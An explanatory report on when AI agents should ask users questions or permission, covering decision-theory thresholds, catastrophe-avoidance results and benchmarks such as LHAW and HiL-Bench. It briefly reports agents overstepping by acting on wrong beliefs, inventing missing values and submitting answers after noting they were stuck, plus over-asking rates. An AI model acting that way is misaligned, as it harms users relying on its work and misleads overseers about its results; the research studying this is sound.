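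For example, suppose an agent has booked a hotel and suspects that the user also needs a rental car. Booking a car the user wants saves them $10 worth of effort, booking one they don't want costs them $30, and a question costs $2. If the user wants a car with probability r, acting is worth 10r − 30(1 − r) dollars on average, asking is worth 10r − 2, and doing nothing is worth zero. Doing nothing is therefore best when r is below 20%, asking is best between 20% and about 93%, and acting is best above that. The higher threshold is again 1 − c/L, with L at $30, and the lower one is the cost of the question divided by the benefit of the car.

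The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the agent should be more certain before acting. A user in a hurry loses more if the agent fails to help, so the agent should act more readily. Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the agent is unsure. If LookOut couldn't identify the day and time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week instead of guessing.

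### When the user only has to say yes

A confirmation request protects only against errors that the user notices. If the user catches an error with probability q, the expected gain from asking for confirmation is (1 − p) × q × L, and the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × q × L > c

Suppose the agent is 90% sure of Illinois and asks the user to confirm the $200 room, at a cost of $2. If the user catches 30% of errors, the request is worth 0.1 × 0.3 × $200 = $6. If the user approves almost everything without reading it and catches only 5% of errors, the request is worth $1, which is less than it costs. The user has to catch at least 10% of errors for the request to break even.

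When users are careless, the agent should look for a better safeguard rather than act more freely. With q at 5%, the agent would need to be only 80% sure to skip the confirmation. At that confidence, booking the room without confirmation still carries an expected loss of $20, of which the confirmation would have removed only $1. The agent could instead ask "Illinois or Missouri?", which nobody can answer with an automatic yes, or book a refundable room.

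The same calculation can put a dollar value on the habit of automatic approval that OpenAI warned about. If a run of trivial prompts lowers q from 30% to 5%, the next confirmation for a $200 room is worth $5 less. That loss is part of the cost of the trivial prompts, even though each one seems cheap.

### When the agent misjudges its confidence

All these calculations depend on p, and language models do not reliably estimate their own uncertainty. If an agent puts the probability of Illinois at 99.5% when it is right only 90% of the time, it will book the non-refundable room without asking, which costs the user $18 more on average than a question would.

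An agent that acts alone whenever its confidence passes a threshold will also act on a disproportionate share of the guesses it is overconfident about. Oil companies have a similar problem when they bid for drilling rights. *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations* (Capen, Clapp and Campbell, in the collection edited by Howard and Matheson) shows that the winner tends to be the company that most overestimated the value of the land. The paper advises companies to bid well below their own estimates. An agent could similarly require more certainty than 1 − c/L before it acts alone.

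Often, though, a rough estimate of p is good enough. The agent should ask about the $200 room if it is 70%, 90% or even 97% sure. A small error in p changes the decision only near the threshold, where asking and acting have similar expected costs, so the wrong choice does little harm. An agent that is wrong but almost certain is more dangerous, because it will act without asking.

Tang and colleagues avoid the need for p by using minimax regret. For each plan the agent could choose without knowing a fact, they find the most the agent could lose, whether or not the fact holds. They value the fact at the smallest of these worst-case losses. In the Springfield case, that is $200 for a non-refundable room and $5 for a refundable one. An agent that compared these amounts with the $2 cost of a question would ask in both cases, even if it were 99.9% sure of Illinois. This protects the agent against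 overconfidence, but it would ask far too often, because it treats remote possibilities as seriously as likely ones.

### Losses that are hard to price

An agent isn't told what each mistake would cost, but it only needs to know whether the loss would be greater than c/(1 − p), where c is the cost of asking and p is the probability that the agent is right. If a question costs $2 and the agent is 90% sure, that threshold is $20. A year of lecture notes might be worth $500 or $50,000 to a professor, but either figure is high enough to justify asking before deleting them.

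People can also set the thresholds themselves. LookOut let users choose how sure it had to be before it asked and before it acted. As Horvitz points out, choosing a threshold implies a view about costs, even if nobody has calculated them. For example, if a question costs $2, and someone wants an agent to ask before any purchase unless it is 98% sure, they are treating a mistaken purchase as a $100 loss.

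Neither approach helps if the agent doesn't recognise what an action will do. An agent that classifies renumbering pages as harmless will set L near zero and won't ask, so ordinary software still has to flag destructive commands.

### Losses that nobody can recover from

Averages can make a ruinous loss look small. If an agent causes a $100,000 loss once in every 100,000 tasks, the average loss is $1 per task. Under the rule above, the agent should never ask a question that costs $2, but a small company might not survive the one loss.

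Part of the solution is to measure L by what the loss would mean to the person who bears it. Howard made the related point, in a 1967 follow-up to the bidding paper, that few decision-makers would be content to look at expected returns alone. In the bidding problem, knowing the lowest rival bid doubles the company's expected profit but also raises its chance of losing money from zero to 1 in 16.

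In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that at each step either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. Because even one catastrophe can't be undone, the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities rather than their average. An agent with a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has a high average, but only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without one.

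Their first main result is that, in general, an agent that asks for help at a rate falling towards zero is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor could always avoid one. The proof divides situations into many small groups, so that the agent can't use what the mentor does in one group to learn about the others. An agent that asks too rarely never gets help in most of the groups and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes almost certain.

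An agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm in which the rate of asking falls to zero and the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor. The agent asks occasionally at random, and whenever a situation is too unlike those in which the mentor has already shown it the action it is considering. It doesn't need to know the probability of a catastrophe, but it must assume that an action that was safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one.

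Gulati and colleagues summarise this work as a proof that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. This is accurate for the general case but leaves out the positive result. The omission may matter less in practice than it seems, because the guaranteed decline in the rate of asking is very slow. If a situation takes ten numbers to describe, the bound on that rate falls by only about 28% over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

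*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the positive result to agents that must also do useful work. To show why help is needed, the paper describes an agent with two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help or prior knowledge, the agent can't tell which is which, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

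These results concern worst cases, and most of what an agent does for a user has much lower stakes. The guarantees also depend on the mentor, and a user who approves every request without reading it is not a safe one, however often the agent asks. Even so, the results support asking in unfamiliar situations where an error would be irreversible, whatever the agent's estimate of p.

### Decisions that belong to the user

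An agent can have a reason to ask for confirmation even when it is certain of the answer. The discussion so far leaves this reason out because it treats confirmation only as a way for the agent to find out whether it has made a mistake. Suppose a user has complained about their job for months, has accepted a better one and has asked the agent to draft a resignation letter. The agent may be 99.9% sure that the user wants to send it this afternoon, but it should still ask before sending it, because the decision to resign belongs to the user.

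Here, the user's confirmation gives the agent permission it didn't have before, even if the agent learns nothing new from it. OpenAI's guidance on the angry email that a user might regret sending is based on a similar idea.

Howard makes the same distinction in *On Making Life and Death Decisions*, also in the 1984 collection. The paper describes methods for weighing risks to a person's life and says that only that person, or an agent they have designated, may ethically use them. Howard holds that nobody may impose a large risk on someone else without consent, even if the calculation favours it. Howard doesn't require consent for every small risk, and compares the difference to the one between a pat on the back and battery. Similarly, an AI agent can choose between two equally good trains without asking, but it needs permission to sign a lease.

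An agent that needs information can get it from a calendar, past behaviour or anyone who knows, but permission has to come from someone with the right to decide. The user can say whether a colleague's spreadsheet looks out of date, but may have no right to have it deleted. Permission can also be given in advance. A user who says "book anything under $250" has already approved the $200 room, so the agent needs to ask only if it is unsure which room the user wants.

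Confirmation is weaker, both as a check and as authorisation, when the user isn't paying attention. A user who taps "yes" without reading hasn't checked the booking or really agreed to its terms. An agent that needs authorisation therefore has to make clear what the user is agreeing to, including the price and whether the action can be undone.

A defender of the cost-benefit approach could reply that being bypassed is itself a loss. If the user would pay V to make the decision themselves, the agent should ask when (1 − p) × L + V > c. Because V doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more certain, this rule explains why the agent should ask about the resignation letter even when it is 99.9% certain. But it also implies that the agent may send the letter without permission if c is high enough, for example because the user is unreachable and the new employer wants proof of resignation by five o'clock.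 Someone who thinks the decision belongs to the user would say the agent should let the deadline pass, unless the user has already authorised it to act.

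## Deciding after the fact whether a question was needed

To tell whether an agent asks too much or too little, testers need to know when in a task it should have checked in. The labels that testers treat as correct are called ground truth. They are easy to get for arithmetic, where a sum has one right answer, but testers can't look up whether an agent should have asked which Springfield the user meant.

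### Why the outcome is not enough

A tester can't tell from the outcome alone whether the agent needed to ask. An agent that picked Illinois by chance makes the same booking as one that found the venue's address in the inbox.

Coding agents sometimes succeed by luck too. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents fixed a fault and passed the tests. In 10.7% of them, the agent succeeded through a weak process, such as blindly retrying or never checking its work. These agents weren't guessing what a user wanted, but a good result can hide that kind of guess too.

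A bad outcome doesn't prove that the agent should have asked. If a question costs $2, an agent that is 99.5% sure which town the user means is right to book a $200 room without asking, even though about one in 200 such bookings will be wrong.

Whether a question was needed also depends on the user, the stakes and what the agent could have found out for itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is reasonable, but permanently deleting it without asking is much harder to justify.

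Researchers label whether a question was needed in four main ways. They remove information from a complete task and see whether agents fail, ask annotators to judge, record what real users do, or apply a written rule.

### Removing information from a complete task

A tester who deletes a fact from instructions that agents can normally follow knows what is missing. If agents then fail, they probably needed that fact and couldn't work it out. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used this method in *LHAW* to build a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

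Pu and colleagues started with three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how agents use a variety of tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software firm, and SWE-Bench Pro tests whether agents can repair real software. The researchers chose tasks that models could already complete, or mostly complete in the case of TheAgentCompany, so that later failures would be due to the missing information.

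A language model then divided each set of instructions into separate pieces of information, of four kinds:

| Kind of information | What the agent doesn't know if it is missing | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", without a reader or a length |
| Constraint | The limits or method to apply | "Book a reasonable flight", without a budget |
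| Input | Where to find the material | "Use the latest dataset", without a location |
| Context | The background needed to understand the request | "Send the report to the team", without saying which team |

The model also estimated how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one. Pu and colleagues used these estimates to choose one or two pieces to delete from each task. One task originally required the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The new version leaves out this instruction but still requires a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column, so a capable agent could probably guess what to do.

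Because agents can fill some gaps themselves, Pu and colleagues ran agents on each variant several times and compared the results. They sorted the gaps into three classes:

- **Outcome-critical:** the agent fails every time.
- **Divergent:** the agent succeeds at least once, but the runs end differently.
- **Benign:** the agent succeeds every time and always reaches the same result.

They discarded variants in which the deletion had just created a different task. For example, if "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists every user has followed the instructions.

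The final benchmark has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. Of the 285, 100 come from MCP-Atlas, 100 from SWE-Bench Pro and 85 from TheAgentCompany.

A question about a benign gap counts as over-asking, because agents reliably succeed without the answer. Pu, Lee and Denton (2026), summarising the work for Scale AI, call such questions unnecessary interruptions. Questions about divergent gaps are harder to judge. If an agent fails in a third of its runs, then under the rule from decision theory it should ask only when a mistake is more than three times as bad as a question.

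### What the LHAW agents asked

On MCP-Atlas, the labels matched what agents needed. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the outcome-critical variants without asking and 70% when it could put questions to a simulated user, a language model that answers in place of a person. On benign variants, it solved 90% without help. (A variant counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.)

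The labels were less reliable on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the variants labeled outcome-critical without the missing information, while GPT-5.2 solved none. One agent may easily fill a gap that another can't, so testers would need to repeat the runs for newer models. The labels are also based on as few as three runs. An agent that succeeds one time in five has about an even chance of failing three times in a row, which would make the gap look outcome-critical.

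The models differed greatly in how often they asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures were 81% and 0%. GPT-5.2's questions raised its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro from 69% to 91%, but on MCP-Atlas it gained less than half as much per question as any other model.

Another language model judged the runs in which agents had asked at least one question:

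| Model | Over-clarified | Under-clarified | Poorly formed questions | Asked about the wrong things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% | 97% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% | 77% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% | 63% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% | 52% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% | 45% | 35% |

The most common fault was packing several questions into one. An agent can also over-clarify and under-clarify in the same run, for example by asking about a file format that the instructions already specify but not about which file to use. Gemini 3 Flash under-clarified in 31% of these runs, but that figure excludes every run in which it asked nothing, so it probably understates how often the model under-clarifies.

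The over-clarification figures may be too high for ordinary use, because Pu and colleagues warned the agents that the task might be missing critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Most users don't give such a warning.

In a further experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was told either that the user was a supervisor waiting to answer questions or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in 300 runs for the supervisor and 124 for the executive, and got less of the work right for the executive. Asking fewer questions is sensible when the user is busy. A question about a divergent gap could therefore be worth asking the supervisor but not the executive, yet the gap's label would be the same for both, because the labels depend only on whether agents fail.

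### Which facts matter and which questions users can answer

Missing facts also differ in how much they matter. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with software issues, which are bug reports or change requests. They had GPT-5 rewrite real issues to leave out certain kinds of information, then tested a coding agent on 700 of the rewritten issues. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full issues to 23.7% with the rewritten ones.

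To find out which omissions mattered most, the researchers used Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among contributors. They estimated how much the presence or absence of each kind of information changed the predicted chance of success, accounting for what else was available. Information about the error, such as an error message, had the largest value (0.183), followed by details of how to implement the fix (0.098), the expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036). The margins of error overlap, so this order is only suggestive.

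How often information is missing seems a poor guide to how much it matters. Only 3% of the badly underspecified issues that experts had annotated lacked details of the software version or environment, but those details were comparatively valuable. A test that gives equal credit for asking about any missing detail would reward an agent as much for asking about a linked document as for asking for the error message.

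An agent can also ask about something important that the user doesn't know. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each question with the full and shortened versions of the issue. They called a question answerable if the answer appeared only in the full version, redundant if it was in the shortened version, and unanswerable if it was in neither. Only about 37% of GPT-5's own questions were answerable. As the number of questions increased, success levelled off and the proportion of answerable questions fell.

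Answerable questions tended to have four features:

- They asked for evidence the user could share, such as an error message.
- They asked for a precise value. "Which Python version?" is answerable, but "What is the optimal version?" is not.
- They asked for the smallest amount of information that would isolate the problem.
- They asked about something the user could do or observe.

The full issue only approximates what a user knows. Someone who reports a bug may remember when it first appeared without having written it down, and GPT-5 would wrongly classify a question about that as unanswerable. The person may also have lost the error message since writing the report.

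### Asking annotators

Testers can also describe a situation to people and ask what a competent assistant would do. This method can assess requests for permission as well as requests for missing facts. Pochampally had three computer science students label 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action. For each scenario, the students chose whether the assistant should act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, exactly two agreed on 70, and each chose a different answer on the other 7.

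The students' agreement with each other was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four responses to choose, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Pochampally therefore treats their labels as "an informed reference point, not as ground truth". Claude Sonnet 5's agreement score varied by up to 25 percentage points depending on which student's labels Pochampally used, but the ranking of the ten models tested was fairly stable. Labels like these are better for comparing models than for measuring exactly how often a model over-asks.

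A high agreement score doesn't prove good judgment. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checked for risky words and for phrases about missing information. It agreed with the students on 69% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did. But it usually gave the same answer even when a detail that should matter changed.

In *ECLAIR* (2025), if three annotators disagreed about whether a query needed clarification, a fourth voted and a fifth broke any tie. *AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise risks, dropped a few items because the request was unclear or several labels were defensible. Both methods produce tidier labels, but a 3–2 vote then looks as certain as a unanimous one, and dropping unclear items removes cases in which an agent most needs judgment.

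Pochampally also used the votes themselves, comparing how often a model chose each response with the share of students who chose it. By this measure, if two of three students would ask, a model does best by asking about two-thirds of the time. That reflects the students' disagreement, but it is an odd goal for an agent that has to decide once.

### Watching real users

Annotators have to imagine what a user would want, but real users show it when they correct the agent. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web agent on 400 tasks and marked each step where the user intervened.

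People stepped in to correct an agent's mistake, rescue it from a loop, redirect it towards what they preferred, or take over when it couldn't handle a menu or a captcha. A question might have prevented the redirections, but it would not have helped with a captcha. The fact that someone had to intervene therefore shows that something went wrong, but not that the agent should have asked.

Some of the users also intervened often, while a "hands-off" group let the agent complete most tasks alone. If a tester labels steps by interventions, the same step can be labeled as needing a check-in for one user but not for another. That may be correct if the users want different things, but a hands-off user may not have noticed a mistake. Guo and colleagues left this group out when they trained models to predict interventions, because it provided none to predict.

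A user may also be away or, like Crane with the PocketOS agent, too slow to intervene. Records of interruptions from agents in everyday use have the same weakness.

People also don't always ask when they should. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied conversations about building structures from blocks. People rarely asked about an ambiguous phrase when it came up. They usually carried on, though the ambiguity could make clarification necessary later. Language models sometimes asked straight away. Testers who took the human behaviour as ground truth would mark those early questions as needless. Carrying on is reasonable when a misplaced block is easy to move, but much less so when the agent is about to make a payment.

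### Applying a written rule

A clause in a specification can determine whether a question was needed, without annotators or repeated runs. In OpenAI's London example, an agent must check in before exceeding the agreed budget, even if the user would have gladly paid more.

Models do well when the rule is this clear. Pochampally tested three models on cases where a written policy determined the correct response, and they scored between 97.3% and 100% on a measure that weights each type of response equally. Their difficulties with the other scenarios therefore don't seem to come from a general inability to follow rules.

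A label of this kind shows only whether the agent followed the rule. If a company requires confirmation for every purchase, an agent that asks before buying a single stamp has complied, but the user may still think the question wasted their time. Annotators will also disagree again if the rule is vague, for example if it forbids "trivial" questions.

Annotators' judgments can also conflict with written rules. In 12 of Pochampally's scenarios, the agent was about to do something the user had not requested, such as moving a meeting when the user had only asked for a list of conflicts. In 8 of those 12, most of the students would have let the agent go ahead. OpenAI's 2025 clause on the scope of autonomy would require approval for an action outside the agreed scope, so an agent that followed it strictly could look overcautious by the students' standards.

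### When people disagree or don't know

Pu and colleagues derive each variant from a complete task with defined results and leave out requests that have several valid readings. This avoids some disagreements and makes grading easier, but it excludes cases like Springfield, where either reading leads to a complete booking.

A grader can also be stricter than the user. One of the original office tasks specifies sky-blue header cells with an exact colour code. If the revised instructions omit the colour but the grader still requires that shade, an agent that chooses another will fail. The missing detail may then look outcome-critical, even though many users would accept any readable colour.

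Automatic grades and users' opinions often differ. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, asked people to play customers in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Among the interactions that the automatic grader marked as failures, people judged 71% successful, and among those it passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Any label based on whether an agent failed therefore depends on who or what judges the interaction.

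Sometimes the user doesn't yet know the answer to a question the agent could ask. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study often left out preferences, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choose something they didn't want. If the agent had asked "Which brand?" at the start, some might have said they didn't mind. A later correction therefore doesn't prove that an early question would have produced a useful answer. Showing participants the product and asking them to confirm it before payment would probably have worked better.

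### The limits of simulated users

In LHAW, GPT-4.1 simulates the user by default. It is given the complete task, the shortened version and the exact information that is missing. Pu and colleagues instruct it to provide that information when asked and to leave other details to the agent's best judgment. It answers immediately, without the impatience a real user might show. Like Howard's clairvoyant, it comes close to showing the most a question could be worth, and asking it has almost no downside.

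Real people are less helpful to agents than simulated users are. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users tended to give more specific information up front. One of them, GPT-4o, was polite about three times as often as people were, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. If a simulated customer volunteers an order number at the start, the agent never has to ask for it, so a test can miss an agent's tendency to ask too few questions.

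The choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model playing the user. The agent's success rate was 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Compared with people in the United States, simulated users made the agent look worse on the hardest tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so testers can't correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. The average gap between simulated and real results was 20.3 percentage points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

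Current methods for checking simulators miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users ten kinds of fault, such as approving broken work or revealing all their requirements at the start. None of the four existing evaluation methods they tested detected more than six, and some overall scores were higher for simulated users told to accept broken work. Their new set of measures detected all ten, but they had designed it in response to these failures. They also tested six simulators against 351 real sessions, and none was best at all three tasks: ranking agents correctly, behaving like users as a group, and preserving each user's goals and constraints.

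Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents still rank in the same order. To measure over-asking, those people would need other work to do at the same time, because a paid participant who is waiting for the next question loses very little by answering it.

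## Scoring agents for asking too much and too little

The simplest way to score an agent is by the share of tasks it completes correctly, but the agent then gets full marks for a task even if it made a lucky guess or asked thirty needless questions.

An agent can also have a high success rate because users correct its mistakes. Tang and colleagues ran a planning agent with 19 people who knew facts that its records lacked. The agent's first plan was unworkable about 6% of the time when it received all of these facts at the start, and 33% of the time when it had to ask for them. People could reject a bad plan, and the agent could revise it up to twice. By the end, the rates had fallen to 4% and 8%, respectively. A tester who looked only at the final plans would miss the errors that people had caught and that a good question would have prevented.

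### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Testers can score an agent's questions directly with two measures from search-engine research. Recall is the share of a task's gaps that the agent asks about. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap. An agent that asks too little has low recall, and one that asks too much has low precision.

Either measure is easy to inflate on its own. An agent can raise its recall by asking about everything, or protect its precision by asking one safe question and guessing the rest. Ask-F1 combines the two in a harmonic mean:

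Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking fifty questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is only 14.5%, compared with an ordinary average of 44%, because a harmonic mean stays close to the lower number.

| What the agent does on a task with five gaps | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
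|---|---|---|---|
| Asks 50 questions and finds 4 gaps | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| Asks 1 question and finds 1 gap | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |
| Asks 10 questions and finds all 5 gaps | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |
| Asks 5 questions and finds 4 gaps | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If each useful question finds a different gap, the formula reduces to twice the number of gaps found, divided by the number of questions plus the number of gaps. In the first row, that is 8/55. An agent that asks nothing therefore scores zero on any task with a gap, even if all its guesses are right.

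### How HiL-Bench works

Researchers at Scale AI introduced Ask-F1 in April 2026 with a benchmark called HiL-Bench. According to Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, it has 300 tasks. Half are coding tasks adapted from SWE-Bench Pro. The other half are adapted from the BIRD benchmark and require the agent to turn a plain-English question into a database query. The researchers chose tasks that leading models already did well and had annotators add 1,131 gaps, nearly four per task.

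About 42% of the gaps are missing information. For example, a request might concern "overcrowded" schools when neither the request nor the database defines overcrowding. Another 36% are ambiguous phrases, such as "the early days of the platform", which could mean almost any period. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

An agent usually can't spot these gaps from the request alone. "Overcrowded" seems clear until the agent searches the database and finds nothing that defines it. The agent has to start work, notice that something is missing, confirm that the answer isn't in the files, and then ask.

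Annotators had to make each gap realistic, and serious enough that a result produced without the missing information would be wrong or unusable. Each gap also needed a single exact answer that an agent could not guess or look up. The researchers rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying three times, and cosmetic ones, such as whether an error message should include an emoji.

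They then kept a task only if agents without help passed it less than 5% of the time and at least one model passed it at least 85% of the time when given all the answers at the start. The first condition shows that luck and inference aren't enough to pass the task, and the second shows that the missing information is the main obstacle.

The test instructs the agent to ask a knowledgeable person about anything it can't resolve itself. The "person" is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a written answer for each gap. If a question targets one of the gaps, the model returns the answer word for word. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It rejects questions that are too broad, and it answers only one part of a question that covers several gaps, so an agent gains nothing by asking about everything at once.

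### The first results

The researchers gave each model three attempts at a task and counted the task as passed if any attempt succeeded, a measure called Pass@3. With full information, models passed 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the coding tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask, the best results were 38% on database tasks and 12% on coding tasks. Scale Labs' web page gives slightly different figures, 39% and 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best combined result, 24%.

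These pass rates are much lower than the share of gaps that agents found (recall), because an agent has to close every gap to complete a task. The highest recall was 61% on database tasks and 36% on coding tasks. An agent that found each of four gaps with 61% probability, independently of the others, would find all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would find all four at least once 36% of the time, which is close to the best score.

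Coding agents probably find fewer gaps because they can fill in a missing requirement with one of many common software patterns, and the result can look right. Database queries more often depend on a company's own definitions, for which an agent has no ready substitute.

The highest published Ask-F1 across both kinds of task was 44%. GPT-5.3 Codex asked few questions, and 56% of them targeted a real gap, but it found only 18% of the gaps. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, found 42% of the gaps, but only 23% of its questions targeted one.

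Agents with similar pass rates can also have different question scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 each passed about 20% of the tasks, but Gemini had an Ask-F1 of 43% and GLM only 30%. Gemini closed more gaps per task but often left at least one open. A user who corrects an agent's work along the way might prefer Gemini, while one who wants finished work would have little reason to prefer either.

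### How each model family failed

The researchers also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and checked samples of its work by hand. They found a different pattern for each developer's models:

| Model | Questions per coding task (3.6 gaps on average) | Questions per database task (4.0 gaps on average) | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.5 | 1.0 | Acts confidently on a wrong belief |
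| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1.8 | 1.7 | Acts confidently on a wrong belief |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 6.6 | Asks widely about databases, then often gets details wrong |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | Explores at length without taking the decisive step |

The GPT models seldom detected missing information. Asked to find mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another task, it used a column called "economic_resilience" to stand for "stable economic conditions", even though the documentation said the column did not exist in the live database. Researchers had seen a similar fault with Noisy ToolBench, a test with unclear instructions in which models often made up missing values instead of asking for them. Letting an agent ask questions changes little if it doesn't detect that information is missing.

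Claude more often recognised a problem but failed to resolve it. The researchers report that in 45% of the database failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal (nine of 20 attempts), it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Claude couldn't ask anyone questions in those attempts. When it could, the figure was eight of 20. With so few attempts, this is weak evidence for a trait of the whole model family, but it suggests that noticing a gap and acting on it are separate skills.

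Gemini's behaviour changed most when it could ask. On database tasks, without the option to ask, it often explored without ever running the critical query. With someone to ask, it ran the query more often, but most of its remaining tool errors came from wrong details in the query. On coding tasks, asking made much less difference.

### The same tasks in commercial coding agents

HiL-Bench runs every model in SWE-agent, a research program that connects models to tools. Most developers instead use commercial products, which have their own instructions and ways of asking the user. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested some of these products on HiL-Bench tasks in May 2026: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, and Google's Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested OpenCode with GLM-5.1, but had to supply a tool for asking the user.

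With their normal settings, the products asked very few questions. Codex passed 7% of the tasks and Claude Code passed 3%. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity all have a built-in tool for asking questions, but in some cases the product's instructions discourage or prevent them once the agent moves from planning to coding. An agent may then discover a gap when it has little freedom to ask about it.

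Trinh and colleagues next wrote detailed instructions about when and how to ask, and added a second tool for asking. The instructions that worked best for Codex said that it must ask and would fail otherwise. They raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7 and its pass rate from 7% to 53%. With similar wording, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions on average, and its pass rate was 12%.

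Claude Code's pass rate rose by 22% in relative terms when the researchers made the instructions on asking questions stricter. The original instructions let agents skip a question if they could find the answer in the code. The stricter version included the line "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough". Claude Code's highest pass rate with any instructions was 15%.

Much of an agent's reluctance to ask therefore comes from the product and its instructions, at least for Codex. But the instructions that worked best would be a nuisance in ordinary use, because an agent that refuses to infer anything from the code will ask about facts it could have looked up. OpenAI's instructions for Codex tell it not to ask such questions. They do little harm to an agent's score on HiL-Bench, because annotators made sure that the answers that matter aren't in the code.

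### Where current models stand

Newer models have overtaken every model in the April results and both of the leading pairings in HiL-Dynamics. The ranking that Scale Labs published in early December 2026 includes old and new models:

| Model | Score | Earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% | None |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.0% | None |
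| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.7% | HiL-Dynamics |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% | HiL-Dynamics |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% | April results |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% | April results, HiL-Dynamics |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% | April results (Pro version) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3% | April results |

The scores in the ranking are unlabeled, but they are almost certainly Pass@3, since most of them correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38%, up from 24% in April, so the test conditions have probably changed. Muse Wonder's 80% is therefore better compared with 38% than with 24%, and is still roughly double. The April finding that no leading model recovered more than a fraction of its full-information performance no longer holds. Several GPT models now pass more than 60% of the tasks, so the earlier explanation that they fail because they rarely notice gaps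 may no longer apply.

Agents are still better at doing a task than at noticing what is missing from it. According to Scale Labs' *Leaderboards*, Claude Opus 5 solves 99% of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of fully specified coding tasks, but passes only 57% of HiL-Bench. The two sets differ, and half of HiL-Bench concerns databases, so poor judgment about asking can't explain the whole difference. Still, an agent that completes nearly every well-described coding task clearly doesn't lack coding ability.

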